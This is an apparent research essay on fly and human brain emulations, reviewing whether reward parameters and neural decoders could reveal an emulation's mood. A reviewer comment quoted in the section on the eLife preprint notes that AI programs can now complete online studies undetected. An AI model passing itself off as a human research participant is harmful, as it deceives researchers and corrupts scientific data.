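On September 3, 2026, researchers published a wiring map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Janelia's *Download the dataset* lists files that include neuron types, predicted neurotransmitters, synapse counts and connection weights. Mineault explains that maps of this kind leave out the exact strength of each synapse, how long its signals take and the electrical properties of individual neurons.

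Within days, programmers had connected simulated fly brains to video games, including *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and *Minecraft* (Gizmodo, 2026). Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from the senses to movement. One simulated fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was trained heavily on one song and can't play others. In some projects, the programmers trained so much extra machinery that the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

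In the *Doom* project, the program stimulates two dopamine cells of a type called PPL101 as punishment whenever the player takes damage. An experimenter could record these cells and plot their activity against the damage. But the programmer, Alex Wormuth, chose to have damage activate them without going through simulated pain-sensing neurons, so their response reflects his settings rather than how bad the damage is for the fly.

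### When the reading returns the modeller's own number

Some whole-brain models include synaptic change. *fly-brain*, a project by the GitHub user lixiang1076, adds a learning rule for the mushroom body to Shiu's model. Someone running the model can type commands to shock the simulated fly, reward it or erase its memory. In one example, the fly receives a sweet stimulus and then a shock, and it avoids the sweet stimulus the next time.

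*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) also models learning in a whole fly brain, and it cites the project. A wiring map doesn't contain a rule for how dopamine changes a synapse, so anyone who builds such a model has to supply the rule and its constants.

Bennett and colleagues' much smaller model shows the problem this creates. They set η to 0.025 in some simulations and to 0.1 in others. An experimenter who calculated η from the recorded dopamine and the change in the synapses would recover the number the researchers had chosen. Even a perfect measurement would reveal nothing about flies that the researchers hadn't put into the model.

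Some readings would still be informative because they don't depend on the constants the modeller chose. In Bennett and colleagues' rule, the learning rate α depends on both the constant η and how many Kenyon cells an odour activates. If one odour activates twice as many cells as another, all else equal, the fly should learn about it twice as fast whatever the value of η. That ratio could come from the mapped wiring, and researchers could test it in real flies. An experimenter can check which readings depend on an assumed constant by doubling it and repeating the measurements.

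The circularity can also be less obvious, as when builders adjust unmeasured values until the model behaves properly. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tests this practice on a mushroom-body model by trying 200 combinations of unmeasured properties. The model learned well in 95 of them. It tended to learn worse when the α′β′ type of Kenyon cell had a larger share of the activity, and it learned well in only 26 of the 105 combinations where that share was above 17.7%.

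Imaging of real flies suggests a high share, but the model mostly fails to learn when the share is high. Someone who adjusted the model until it learned would therefore tend to choose values that disagree with the imaging. The researchers can't tell whether the model lacks something important or the imaging data are misleading. Either way, an emulation that learns like a fly may have the wrong internal values, and an accurate reading of those values would then be wrong about the fly.

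### The measurements still missing

Researchers could measure how much a synapse weakens in living flies for a known amount of dopamine and use that figure in the model. The reading would then return a real biological value. But if the builders entered it as a fixed number, it would describe the flies in the original experiment, and nothing that happened to the emulated fly could change it. Stress would therefore have no effect on the learning rate, so the learning rate couldn't be used to detect stress.

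The builders of an emulation would need to know how stress, hunger and past experience alter the response to dopamine. Much of this probably depends on chemicals that present models omit. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors for acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin work in flies, but that flies also have about 50 genes for neuropeptides, another large class of signalling chemicals. Electrical recordings from fly neurons are also scarce. As of September 2025, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural resting rate.

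The wiring map could reduce the number of experiments. Pospisil and colleagues, as described by Zanichelli and colleagues, propose stimulating neurons and measuring how strongly each one affects the others. Only about 0.01% of possible pairs of fly neurons are directly connected, so if researchers can ignore the rest, they have about ten thousand times fewer direct effects to measure. The emulation's connection strengths would then come from measurements in living flies instead of one tuned constant, but researchers would have to repeat the measurements in stressed flies to learn what stress changes.

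No published work appears to have used reward sensitivity, learning rate or any similar reading from an emulation as a sign of its mood. The public simulations prompted one Reddit user to worry that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replies that these simulated brains are not conscious.

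## From reward parameters to mood

Even a perfect measurement of reward sensitivity or prediction-error gain would describe how a subject responds to rewards, not how the subject feels. To connect the two, researchers ask people to rate their happiness repeatedly while winning and losing money, then work out which events change the ratings and by how much.

### A model of momentary happiness

Robb Rutledge and colleagues published the standard model in 2014. In their game, a player repeatedly chooses between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two possible outcomes. After every two or three choices, the player moves a cursor along a line to show how happy they are at that moment. The model predicts the rating after trial t from everything that has happened so far:

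happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w2 Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the present one. The terms are:

- w0, the baseline mood, which is left after the effects of recent events are accounted for.
- CR, the certain reward, which is the sure amount if the player took it and zero otherwise.
- EV, the expected value, which is the average payout of the gamble if the player chose it.
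- RPE, the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the effect of an event fades.

The last weight, w3, is the emotional weight of prediction errors.

Suppose a player rates happiness from 0 to 100 and has a baseline of 50. Let w1 and w2 be 5 points per pound, w3 be 8 and γ be 0.34. The player takes a gamble that pays £2 or nothing with equal chances, so the expected value is £1. A win is £1 better than expected and gives a rating of 50 + 5 + 8 = 63. A loss gives 50 + 5 − 8 = 47. If the player then takes a sure £1, the rating is 50 + 0.34 × 13 + 5, or about 59, after the win and about 54 after the loss. Three trials after any event, 4% of its effect remains.

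The same weights also show how expectations can spoil a prize. The payout equals EV + RPE, so the contribution of a gamble is

w2 × EV + w3 × (payout − EV) = w3 × payout − (w3 − w2) × EV.

For this player, every pound won adds 8 points and every pound expected takes away 3.

These weights are not learning parameters, because researchers fit them to happiness ratings rather than choices, and the game displays its odds, so players don't have to learn them. Two people could make the same choices while one is delighted by each win and the other hardly notices.

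Reward sensitivity should still affect the ratings. The model uses amounts in pounds, regardless of how much the player values a pound. If someone valued a pound half as much, and nothing else differed, w1, w2 and w3 would all be half as large. The simplest account of anhedonia therefore predicts that all three weights are low in depressed people.

### Normal reactions to winning in depressed people

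Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, tested this prediction and the related one that depression weakens the brain's error signal. To measure the brain signal, they scanned 32 people with moderate depression and 20 healthy people while they chose between lotteries. Players won or lost £1 and did not have to learn anything. Both groups made the right choice about 97% of the time, so poor play could not explain a difference between them.

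In the depressed group, activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, rose with both the expected value and the prediction error. Neither signal differed significantly from the healthy group's, and the error signal was, if anything, slightly larger in the patients. It was also unrelated to the severity of their depression or to their answers to a question about anhedonia. Kumar and colleagues had used a learning task and found a signal 0.77 standard deviations weaker in depression. With only 52 people, Rutledge and colleagues could have missed a small reduction, but probably not one that large.

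Most of the patients were taking antidepressants, which might have restored a weak signal. The nine who were not taking them did not clearly differ from the rest, but nine people are too few to rule this out.

Rutledge and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker signals in learning tasks. Depression might change how other cells respond to dopamine, leaving the error signal itself intact. Or depressed people might misunderstand the task, so that their expectations differ from those the researchers calculated. A healthy error signal could then look weak because the researchers compared it with the wrong numbers.

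In the gambling game, 54 depressed and 20 healthy people each made 160 choices and rated their happiness 66 times. All three weights were positive in the depressed group, and none differed significantly from the healthy group's. This counts against a general loss of reward value, at least for small sums of money.

Baseline mood did differ, with a lower w0 in people with more severe symptoms (correlations of −0.54 and −0.50 on two depression scales). These figures include the healthy volunteers, whose depression scores were close to zero, so they partly reflect the gap between patients and volunteers. The correlation could be weaker among patients alone.

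The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,833 people who played a shorter version on their phones. Baseline mood was again lower in people with more depressive symptoms (−0.30). The emotional weight of prediction errors was slightly higher in these people (0.05), the opposite of what we would expect in anhedonia. Both results held among the 1,301 people who had never taken antidepressants. The researchers estimated five numbers from only 12 ratings per phone user, so the true link between depressive symptoms and baseline mood may be stronger than −0.30.

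Baseline mood was not specific to anhedonia either. It correlated at −0.25 with the questionnaire's anhedonia items and at −0.30 with all the other items. The emotional weight of prediction errors was not significantly related to anhedonia.

The parameter that best tracked depression, w0, does not depend on rewards. It is close to a player's average happiness rating with the effects of wins and losses removed, so its correlation with a depression questionnaire mostly links one report of feeling low with another, made on a different day. The model gives no way to calculate w0 from a player's reward sensitivity, learning rate and prediction-error gain, even if all three are known exactly.

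### Separating depression from anxiety

*Dissociable Roles of Reward Prediction Error in the Contrasting Mood Dynamics* (Wang et al., 2026), a preprint published by the journal eLife, challenges the finding that depressed people react normally to prediction errors. The study used the same gambling game and happiness model with 2,043 participants, mostly members of the public but including one sample of 116 patients.

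People who score high on depression questionnaires usually score high on anxiety questionnaires too. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, to split the scores into three parts: one common to depression and anxiety, one specific to depression and one specific to anxiety.

Prediction errors had less emotional weight in people with more of the depression-specific part, with correlations of about −0.14 to −0.22. They tended to have more weight in people with more of the anxiety-specific part, whose happiness also fluctuated more, though not significantly in every sample.

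If the two conditions have opposite effects, an ordinary depression score could hide both. Suppose that such a score has a correlation of 0.4 with the depression-specific part and 0.3 with the anxiety-specific part. Suppose also that these parts have correlations of −0.18 and 0.15 with the emotional weight, and that the common part has none. The ordinary score would then have a correlation of

0.4 × (−0.18) + 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03,

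which even a study with 1,800 people would probably miss. The inputs are invented, apart from the −0.18, which is in the middle of the preprint's range.

The details of the 2017 study fit this explanation fairly well. Rutledge and colleagues kept anyone whose main diagnosis was an anxiety disorder out of the laboratory sample, where the correlations between symptoms and emotional weight were −0.13 and −0.15, close to the bottom of the preprint's range. They counted as null results because, with 74 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be significant. The phone users were anonymous, and many of the depressed ones were probably anxious as well. Among the phone users, the correlation was slightly positive.

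The anhedonia result fits less well. In the theory behind this division of symptoms, a lack of positive feeling is the part specific to depression. Anhedonia should therefore have correlated with a lower emotional weight among the phone users, but the correlation was 0.04. The anhedonia score came from only a few items of one questionnaire, so it may have been too crude to show the link.

Three reviewers assessed the preprint for eLife, and all were largely positive. Their main objection is that the anxiety-specific part was not consistently related to the emotional weight in the separate samples. The effect became clear only when the researchers pooled the samples, and it did not appear in the patients. One reviewer thinks 116 patients may be too few to detect it, because so many of them have both conditions.

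Another reviewer asked whether the results have the same signs with ordinary depression and anxiety scores. This matters because the depression-specific part is what remains of depression after removing everything it shares with anxiety. A patient who is severely depressed and severely anxious could have an average score on it. The finding therefore doesn't imply that a typical depressed patient reacts weakly to good surprises.

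The same reviewer noted that the study had no questionnaire on an unrelated condition, such as compulsive behaviour. Most people score low on questionnaires like these, so someone who answers carelessly can easily score high. That person may also move the happiness cursor carelessly, which could create a false link between symptoms and emotional weight. The reviewer also asked when the researchers collected the data, since AI programs can now complete online studies undetected. The published version does not yet answer these points.

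The depression result is the better supported of the two because it also appeared in the patients. But even a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in emotional weight.

### Exam grades

Small bets may be too trivial to reveal a difference. In *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors*, Villano and Heller (2024) studied the release of midterm grades in university chemistry courses, which mattered more to participants. Students who twice failed to pass the introductory course could lose their place on the path to medical school.

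The analysis of depression included 687 students. Within half an hour of each exam, they predicted their grade, and the researchers subtracted this prediction from the actual grade to get the prediction error. After opening their results, students received a short survey about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours.

A grade 15 points better than predicted initially raised students' positive feelings by 0.71 standard deviations, measured against each student's ordinary ups and downs, while a grade 15 points worse lowered them by 1.94. Seven and a half hours later, positive feelings were still 0.65 standard deviations below usual after the bad surprise, but only 0.14 above usual after the good one.

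Depression seems to have blunted students' reactions to both good and bad surprises, but more so to good ones. According to the fitted model, a grade 15 points above the prediction initially raised the mood of students without depression nearly twice as much as that of moderately depressed students. The difference after good surprises was 0.50 standard deviations. The abstract reports no effect for bad surprises, but the paper gives a difference of 0.23, with depressed students reacting less.

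Anxiety scores were not related to how strongly students reacted to surprises. These results therefore support the eLife preprint's findings about depression but not those about anxiety. However, Villano and Heller used an ordinary anxiety score, which includes whatever anxiety shares with depression.

A good grade also leaves more room for interpretation than a £1 win. Villano and Heller suggest that depressed students may attribute an unexpectedly good result to luck and so learn little from it about their ability or their future. Their dopamine neurons might respond normally to the grade while their mood barely changes. In that case, the low emotional weight would come from their beliefs about themselves, and a measurement of prediction-error gain would not detect it.

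The predictions may not have been sincere, either. A student who fears disappointment might write down 65 while hoping for 75. A grade of 80 would then count as a 15-point surprise but feel like a five-point one. If depressed students do this more often, their reactions would look blunted even when normal.

### Happiness that ignores the size of the prize

In most experiments, a surprising win is also a valuable one, so researchers can't tell which of the two makes people happy. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated surprise from value with a game in which two cars raced each other. Players saw how many points each car would earn them if it won, but had to learn each car's chance of winning from experience. The points changed at random from race to race and did not help predict the winner.

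Suppose a player thinks a car has a 60% chance of winning, and it wins. The error in the predicted probability is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whatever the prize. The error in the predicted reward is 4 points if the prize was 10, and 16 points if it was 40. Only the error in probability helps the player choose better next time.

The 75 healthy participants took the prizes into account when they chose. When the car less likely to win was the better bet because of its prize, they picked it more often than not. But their happiness mostly followed the error in probability. When the chances stayed the same throughout, a model based on that error explained 50% of the variation in happiness ratings, compared with 38% for one based on reward. When the better car changed every 20 races, the figures were 44% and 39%.

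A model that counted only recent wins and losses, ignoring both surprise and prize size, matched Blain and Rutledge's best model when the chances of winning kept changing and came close when they were stable. The evidence that surprise affects mood is therefore weaker than the evidence that prize size doesn't affect it.

This is a problem for inferring mood from reward sensitivity. The players' choices show that they valued a 40-point prize more than a 10-point one, yet the larger prize did not make them much happier. Blain and Rutledge expect that prize size would affect happiness in a game where players had to learn about prizes. If so, how closely a reward parameter is related to happiness depends on what the subject is trying to learn.

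The emotional weight was also largely unrelated to the learning rate. Players' average learning rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47 when the better car kept changing, while the emotional weight of errors fell slightly. Faster learners reacted to errors no more or less strongly than slower learners. But a player's emotional weight in one version of the game predicted their weight in the other (a correlation of 0.44), so it seems to be a fairly stable trait.

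Depressive symptoms were unrelated to learning rate, choice consistency and emotional weight. They were related to baseline mood, but only when the better car kept changing (−0.28, compared with −0.07 when it did not). The participants were healthy, so few can have had severe symptoms. Still, the result suggests that even happiness ratings can fail to reveal low mood in a calm, predictable setting. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (2026) similarly reports, in a larger sample of more than 1,500 people, that well-being was unrelated to how far habit, as opposed to reward learning, explained their use of social media.

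### When mood changes the value of rewards

So far the effects have run from rewards to mood, but mood may also affect how much a reward is worth. In 2015, Eran Eldar and Yael Niv proposed a model in which the prediction error is

δ = f^m × r − Q,

where m is mood, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and f is a constant for each person. With f = 1.5, a reward of 1 feels like 1.28 in a good mood (m = 0.6) and like 0.78 in a bad one (m = −0.6). Mood in turn follows recent prediction errors. A few lucky results improve mood, which makes the next rewards seem larger than expected and improves mood again. Expectations eventually rise too high, disappointments follow, and the process runs in reverse. Eldar and Niv used this cycle to explain unstable mood, as in bipolar disorder.

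*Mood as Representation of Momentum* suggests why an animal might benefit from such a link. After good rain, every tree in a forest bears more fruit. An animal that learned about each tree separately would have to be surprised by each one. If the first few surprises put it in a good mood, and that mood raised its expectations of all the trees, it would adjust much faster.

In this model f^m takes the place of ρ, so low reward sensitivity would be an effect of bad mood and might be a good sign of it. But the size of the effect depends on f. A person with an f of 1 values rewards the same in every mood, so we could not infer how they felt from their reward sensitivity.

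Experiments give the idea mixed support. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, people won or lost on a wheel of fortune before learning which shapes gave rewards most often. The wheel's outcome changed their mood throughout the learning task, but did not significantly change how often they chose the better shape. These choices are a weak test of the idea, because a good mood that raised the value of every reward would not change which shape was better. The researchers did find differences in people's preferences one and two days later.

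*Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations* (2018) comes closest to reading mood from an internal signal. Researchers followed people over several days with a learning game and body sensors. Participants' mood tended to improve after periods when the researchers could detect prediction errors more accurately in the recordings. A signal may be easier to detect because it is stronger or because there is less noise around it, so detectability is not quite a measure of prediction-error gain. The study also compared different times in the same person's life, which avoids having to decide what a normal signal is.

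### Lowering and raising dopamine and serotonin

If weak reward signals cause low mood, people should feel worse when researchers weaken those signals. One way to test this is through diet. The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System*, a drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan can temporarily cut serotonin production by up to 90%. A similar drink without phenylalanine and tyrosine reduces dopamine and noradrenaline.

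*Dopamine in the Brain* summarises a 2007 analysis in which Ruhé and colleagues pooled experiments that had used these drinks or drugs with similar effects. Lowering serotonin, or dopamine and noradrenaline, did not lower mood in healthy people, except slightly in those with a family history of depression. Among people who had recovered from depression and were no longer taking medication, the drink that reduces serotonin lowered mood moderately, and the one that reduces dopamine did not affect it.

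The effect also depends on the dose. In an experiment with 20 people who had recovered from depression and had responded well to drugs that act on serotonin, 100 grams of the tryptophan-free mixture temporarily brought back their symptoms, while 50 grams had little effect. Women reacted more strongly than men.

These results fit poorly with the idea that a weak dopamine signal is enough to make someone feel low. The same chemical change made some people ill but did not change the mood of others, so past illness or family history must affect what the change does. However, the diets reduce dopamine only partly and for hours, and a mood that takes weeks to develop might not respond so quickly. The drug that Mahmud and Efremov describe blocks dopamine production, and it may bring symptoms back when the diet doesn't because the drug removes more dopamine. Ruhé and colleagues' results concern mood,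 so they don't show how far the diets changed anyone's reward sensitivity or prediction-error gain.

Raising dopamine has clearer effects, at least briefly. Rutledge and colleagues (2015) gave people L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, while they played the gambling game. As Blain and Rutledge describe the result, small rewards then made people about as happy as large ones. The drug affected only their reactions to rewards, so it seems to have changed how they felt about winning without improving their overall mood.

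A longer trial, *Pramipexole augmentation for the acute phase of treatment-resistant, unipolar depression* (2025), measured depression itself. Michael Browning and colleagues gave 150 people whose depression had not responded to earlier treatments either pramipexole or a placebo on top of their usual antidepressant. After 12 weeks, symptoms had fallen by about six points on a 27-point scale with pramipexole and about two with placebo. That is a large difference for these patients, but a fifth of those on pramipexole stopped because of side effects, compared with one in twenty on placebo.

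The trial is good evidence that a drug acting on dopamine receptors can relieve depression. It is much weaker evidence about which reward parameter matters, because pramipexole could help by making rewards more valuable, by strengthening the effect of dopamine on synapses, or by giving people more energy to seek out rewards. The patients also took far more of the drug, for far longer, than the volunteers whose learning rate fell after a single low dose, and it may act differently at higher doses.

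### Weak reward responses without low mood

Even if low mood usually weakens the response to reward, other things can weaken it too. The most ordinary is a full stomach, which probably explains why sucrose lost value for Verharen and colleagues' mice when they had other food. This is fairly easy to rule out, because a full stomach should reduce the response to food much more than the response to company or a running wheel, and the effect should pass within hours. Anhedonia should affect several kinds of reward and persist after a fast.

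Drugs are harder to rule out, because they can affect every kind of reward at once. A single dose of pramipexole lowered volunteers' learning rate but is unlikely to have made them depressed. Westbrook and colleagues found that sulpiride made people rely less on working memory, which could also lower a learning rate fitted to their choices. An unusual parameter in patients who take medication may therefore reflect the illness, the treatment or both.

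Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients become apathetic, meaning they lose the motivation to start or pursue things. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy in Parkinson's disease* (2016), Kinan Muhammed and colleagues offered 40 patients different sums of money and measured how much their pupils widened. In healthy people, the pupils widen more for larger sums. This response was weaker in more apathetic patients and when patients were off their dopamine medication.

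Apathy of this kind often comes without depression. Lindsey Kirsch-Darrow and colleagues assessed 80 people with Parkinson's disease in *Dissociating apathy and depression in Parkinson disease* (2006) and found that about 29% were apathetic but not depressed. Such a patient may have little interest in a reward, and a weak bodily response to it, without feeling sad. Because apathy overlaps with the loss of interest seen in anhedonia, a researcher might correctly infer low motivation from the patient's low reward sensitivity but wrongly infer low mood.

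## How much a reading would tell about an emulation's mood

Suppose an experimenter finds that an emulated person has an unusually low reward parameter. Low mood could explain it, but so could apathy, a simulated drug or a recent change of task. How worried she should be depends on how much the parameter differs between people in low mood and everyone else, and on how common low mood is.

### A worked example

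In Pike and Robinson's conventional meta-analysis, patients and healthy people differed in inverse temperature by an average of 0.215 standard deviations. The calculation below uses that figure as an illustration. It assumes that inverse temperature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and that emulations resemble the people in those studies. It also treats a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder as if it were low mood.

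If patients average d standard deviations below healthy people, the chance that a random patient has a lower value than a random healthy person is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For a difference of 0.215, that chance is 56%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

An internal reading might remove measurement error. If half the variance in the fitted values was error, removing it would multiply their standard deviation by √0.5. The same gap between the groups would then be 0.215/√0.5, or about 0.30 standard deviations, and the 56% would rise to about 58%.

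Suppose 100 of 1,000 emulations are in low mood, and the experimenter, who has perfect readings, flags any that fall among the lowest 10% of healthy values. She would flag about 16 of the 100 in low mood and 90 of the other 900. A flagged emulation would then have about a 15% chance of being in low mood (16 of 106), up from 10% before the reading. Of the 894 she doesn't flag, 84 would be in low mood, or 9.4%, so a normal reading offers almost no reassurance.

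| Difference between groups | Low moods caught | Chance of low mood after an alarm | Chance after a normal reading | Healthy emulations flagged if the rule must catch 90% of low moods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.215 (with error) | 14% | 14% | 9.6% | 86% |
| 0.30 (error removed) | 16% | 15% | 9.4% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 30% | 7.0% | 61% |

Perfect measurement moves the experimenter only from the first row to the second, because it can't strengthen a weak link between the parameter and mood. Reaching the third row requires a link stronger than the 0.77 standard deviations that Kumar and colleagues found for the brain's error signal in a small study.

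An extreme reading would be more informative, but extreme readings are rare. With a difference of 0.30, a reading must be 2.4 standard deviations below the healthy average to double the odds of low mood. Only about one in 60 emulations in low mood would have a reading that low.

### Comparing an emulation with itself

Much of the spread between people probably has nothing to do with their current mood. Some people care more about money than others. An experimenter can remove these lasting differences by comparing an emulation's reading with its own earlier readings.

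Suppose that lasting differences account for 80% of the variance between emulations and that low mood lowers each one's parameter by the same 0.30. If the experimenter compares a new reading with the average of many earlier ones from the same emulation, only the other 20% of the variance obscures the fall. The fall is then 0.30/√0.2, or about 0.67 standard deviations. Flagging the lowest 10% of an emulation's ordinary values would raise the chance of low mood from 10% to about 23%, instead of 15%. A single earlier reading is a poorer baseline because it also varies randomly, and using one would reduce the fall to 0.47 standard deviations.

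A reading would show a drop in an emulation's mood only if the parameter falls when mood does. If weak responses to reward are a lasting trait that makes people prone to depression, as some studies of adolescents suggest, an emulation could become depressed without any change in its reading.

Brain activity seems to follow mood within a person. Mirchi, Betzel and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking mood fluctuations with functional network patterns*, analysed a year of scans and mood ratings from one volunteer. The pattern of connections between brain regions at rest tracked the volunteer's daily mood, and the brain's main networks interacted more when mood was good. But the pattern may not apply to anyone else, because the method searches for whichever connections best match mood and the study had only one subject.

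A state saved before a hard month would make a good baseline, but an emulation that has been miserable since it started running has no better earlier state to compare with.

The emulation's biological original could provide a baseline. Researchers would record the original's choices and whatever brain activity they could before the scan, then repeat the measurements on the emulation. They would have to compare parameters fitted to those measurements, since nobody could have taken an internal reading from the original. A mismatch could mean low mood or a badly built emulation, and the comparison alone would not show which. A close match would not rule out low mood, because if the original was depressed when scanned, a faithful emulation would be depressed too.

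### Adding behaviour and self-report

Several weak measures can be combined into a stronger one. If each separates the groups by d and their errors are independent, n of them together separate the groups by d√n. Two measures at 0.30 give 0.42, and it takes 11 to reach 1.0. Reward parameters are unlikely to be that independent. A learning rate and a reward sensitivity from the same brain may both fall because the emulation is tired, in which case the second measure adds little.

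A different kind of evidence would help more. In *Affective bias predicts changes in depression during deep brain stimulation therapy*, Cui, Mocchi and colleagues (2025) had patients judge the emotion in faces. Patients whose judgments were more negative tended to have more severe depression, especially when the faces were happy. A human emulation could do the same task, and the experimenter would not have to rely on its account of its own feelings.

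A researcher could also just ask a human emulation about its mood. In the studies of momentary happiness, the strongest correlate of depression was baseline mood, which comes from people's own ratings and not from how they respond to rewards. If the emulation is free to answer honestly, its answer is probably a better guide to its mood than any reward parameter. An internal reading is most useful when the emulation can't answer, as with a mouse, or when there is reason to distrust its answer.

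### Decoding mood from brain activity

Researchers can also look directly for brain activity that goes with mood, without using the reward parameters. Sani and colleagues (2018), in *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity*, did this with seven people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Each person filled in a short mood questionnaire on a tablet about a dozen times over several days.

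A dozen mood reports is very little data for interpreting signals from many electrodes, so the researchers' algorithm picked out a small set of brain regions for each person, compressed the signals from those regions into a few numbers and related only those numbers to mood. To test the decoder, the researchers left out one report, trained it on the rest and predicted the missing one, repeating this for every report. The predictions worked in all seven people, and the useful regions were mostly in the limbic system, which earlier imaging had linked to emotion.

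Each person had their own decoder, so the study doesn't show that a decoder trained on one brain would work on another. It also covered ordinary mood changes over a few days in people who weren't selected for depression.

*Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what an emulation would need. The researchers treated ten people with treatment-resistant depression by stimulating the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. After 24 weeks, nine had improved by at least half and seven were in remission. The implanted device also recorded electrical activity in the brain, and six patients' recordings were usable.

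Five of the six patients recovered in the typical way, and all five were clearly ill in the first four weeks and better in the last four. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these periods apart. They trained it on four patients and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each patient. Given one recording from a sick week and one from a well week, it would rank them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 56% on the same scale for inverse temperature. Under the assumptions of the worked example, flagging the lowest 10% of readings would catch 62% of low moods, and the chance of low mood would be about 41% after an alarm, up from 10% without that information.

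That comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, because it only had to separate severe depression from recovery, with no states in between, in five patients who all responded well to treatment. The sick weeks also always came first, so other changes over the six months of treatment, such as healing around the electrodes, could have helped the classifier tell the two apart.

The best evidence against this worry comes from the sixth patient, who was well at first and relapsed after about four months in remission, so the order was reversed. A score derived from the other five patients' recordings still indicated health and then illness. It crossed the line into illness in week 12, five weeks before the standard interview detected the relapse, and it agreed with the interview in 75% of weeks overall. This is impressive for a score never fitted to that patient, but it is a single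 case, and the researchers analysed it afterward.

In another patient, the brain-signal score indicated recovery well before the interviews did. The researchers checked the individual interview items and found that rising anxiety had kept the total high, while the core symptoms of depression had not worsened. The psychiatrist's notes supported this explanation. If it is right, the brain signal was the better guide, although such explanations are easier to find once the mismatch is known.

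The direction of a change can also mislead. Compared with the weeks before treatment, one of the slower rhythms in the score, between 13 and 20 cycles per second, was weaker during the first month of stimulation but stronger by the end. Someone who studied only the first month might have taken a weaker rhythm as a sign of recovery.

The newest of these studies found a brain signal that predicted improvement in depression and anxiety much better than improvement in anhedonia. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, treated 26 patients by stimulating a small anxiety-related region near the amygdala. In the 17 with usable early recordings, a weaker theta rhythm (a slow brain wave) in that region predicted more improvement after three months. The strength of the rhythm accounted for 55% of the variation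 in improvement for depression, 54% for anxiety and 15% for anhedonia, and the anhedonia result could easily be chance in so small a group.

During a later phase, nine patients rated their mood and anxiety alongside 110 recordings. The theta rhythm rose slightly with anxiety (a correlation of 0.24) but had no significant relation to mood. So a signal that helps predict who will recover from depression may not show how a patient feels at the moment. The patients' anhedonia before surgery was also unrelated to the severity of their depression. This is another reason not to treat anhedonia as a measure of low mood, although such a relation is harder to detect when everyone in the trial is severely depressed.

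Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their testing method may have let information leak between the training and test data, and that they haven't shown the signal works in new patients. The editorial *Bridging electrophysiological markers from preclinical to clinical neuropsychiatric research* calls for replication and independent validation before doctors use any such marker to make decisions about individuals.

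### Using a decoder on an emulation

The most promising case would be an emulation of someone whose brain activity had been recorded with electrodes. Researchers could train a decoder on those recordings, then apply it to the emulation. Because electrodes measure the combined voltage of many cells, researchers would have to calculate the same quantity from the simulated neurons. The emulation would also have to reproduce the brain's rhythms, which is doubtful while builders leave out most of the chemicals that influence those rhythms.

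Without such a person, the experimenter would have to train a new decoder on the emulation itself. She could record every simulated neuron, but she would still need examples of good and bad moods. Restoring one saved state and asking the same question a thousand times would only give her answers about one mood. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* shows one way to work with few ratings. The researchers had 30 patients rate their mood on only a quarter of trials and used a model of mood to estimate it on every trial. But a decoder trained on those estimates partly learns to predict the model, including its mistakes.

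A mouse can't rate its mood. The experimenter could train a decoder to distinguish recordings made before stress from those made after it, but this would only detect stress. She still wouldn't know whether a stressed mouse is in a low mood.

### States that no patient has been in

All these links come from people and animals whose brains work more or less normally. But Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation, Emma, whose builders set many of her parameters to averages across thousands of brains. At first, she is too incoherent to have anything like beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has emotions in a broken stream of consciousness. She thinks coherently only after another million years or so of trial and error.

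Her reward sensitivity during those years might measure as normal. Her dopamine cells could respond to simulated money as a healthy person's do while she experiences something like a nightmare. No study has tested whether the usual relation between reward and mood holds in such a state, and we have no particular reason to expect it to.

Decoders have the same weakness, but it is easier to overlook. A classifier trained on sick and well recordings assigns some score to any input, including a seizure or random noise. The experimenter would see an ordinary-looking number and no sign that it was meaningless. She could guard against this by first checking whether the emulation's overall activity resembles any recorded from real brains. If it doesn't, she should record that no reading was possible. Under a cautious policy, that would be a reason to pause the emulation, since an unfamiliar state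 could be worse than anything in the data.

An emulation might pass the check and still differ from a healthy brain in a way that matters for how it feels, because the check covers only what the experimenter thought to compare.

### Improving the reading without improving the mood

A developer who can read a parameter can usually change it. The simplest way to raise an emulation's reward sensitivity would be to double its response to every reward. If the developer also doubled its stored expectations and halved the inverse temperature, its reward sensitivity reading would double but it would make exactly the same choices, so nothing in its behaviour would suggest that its life had improved.

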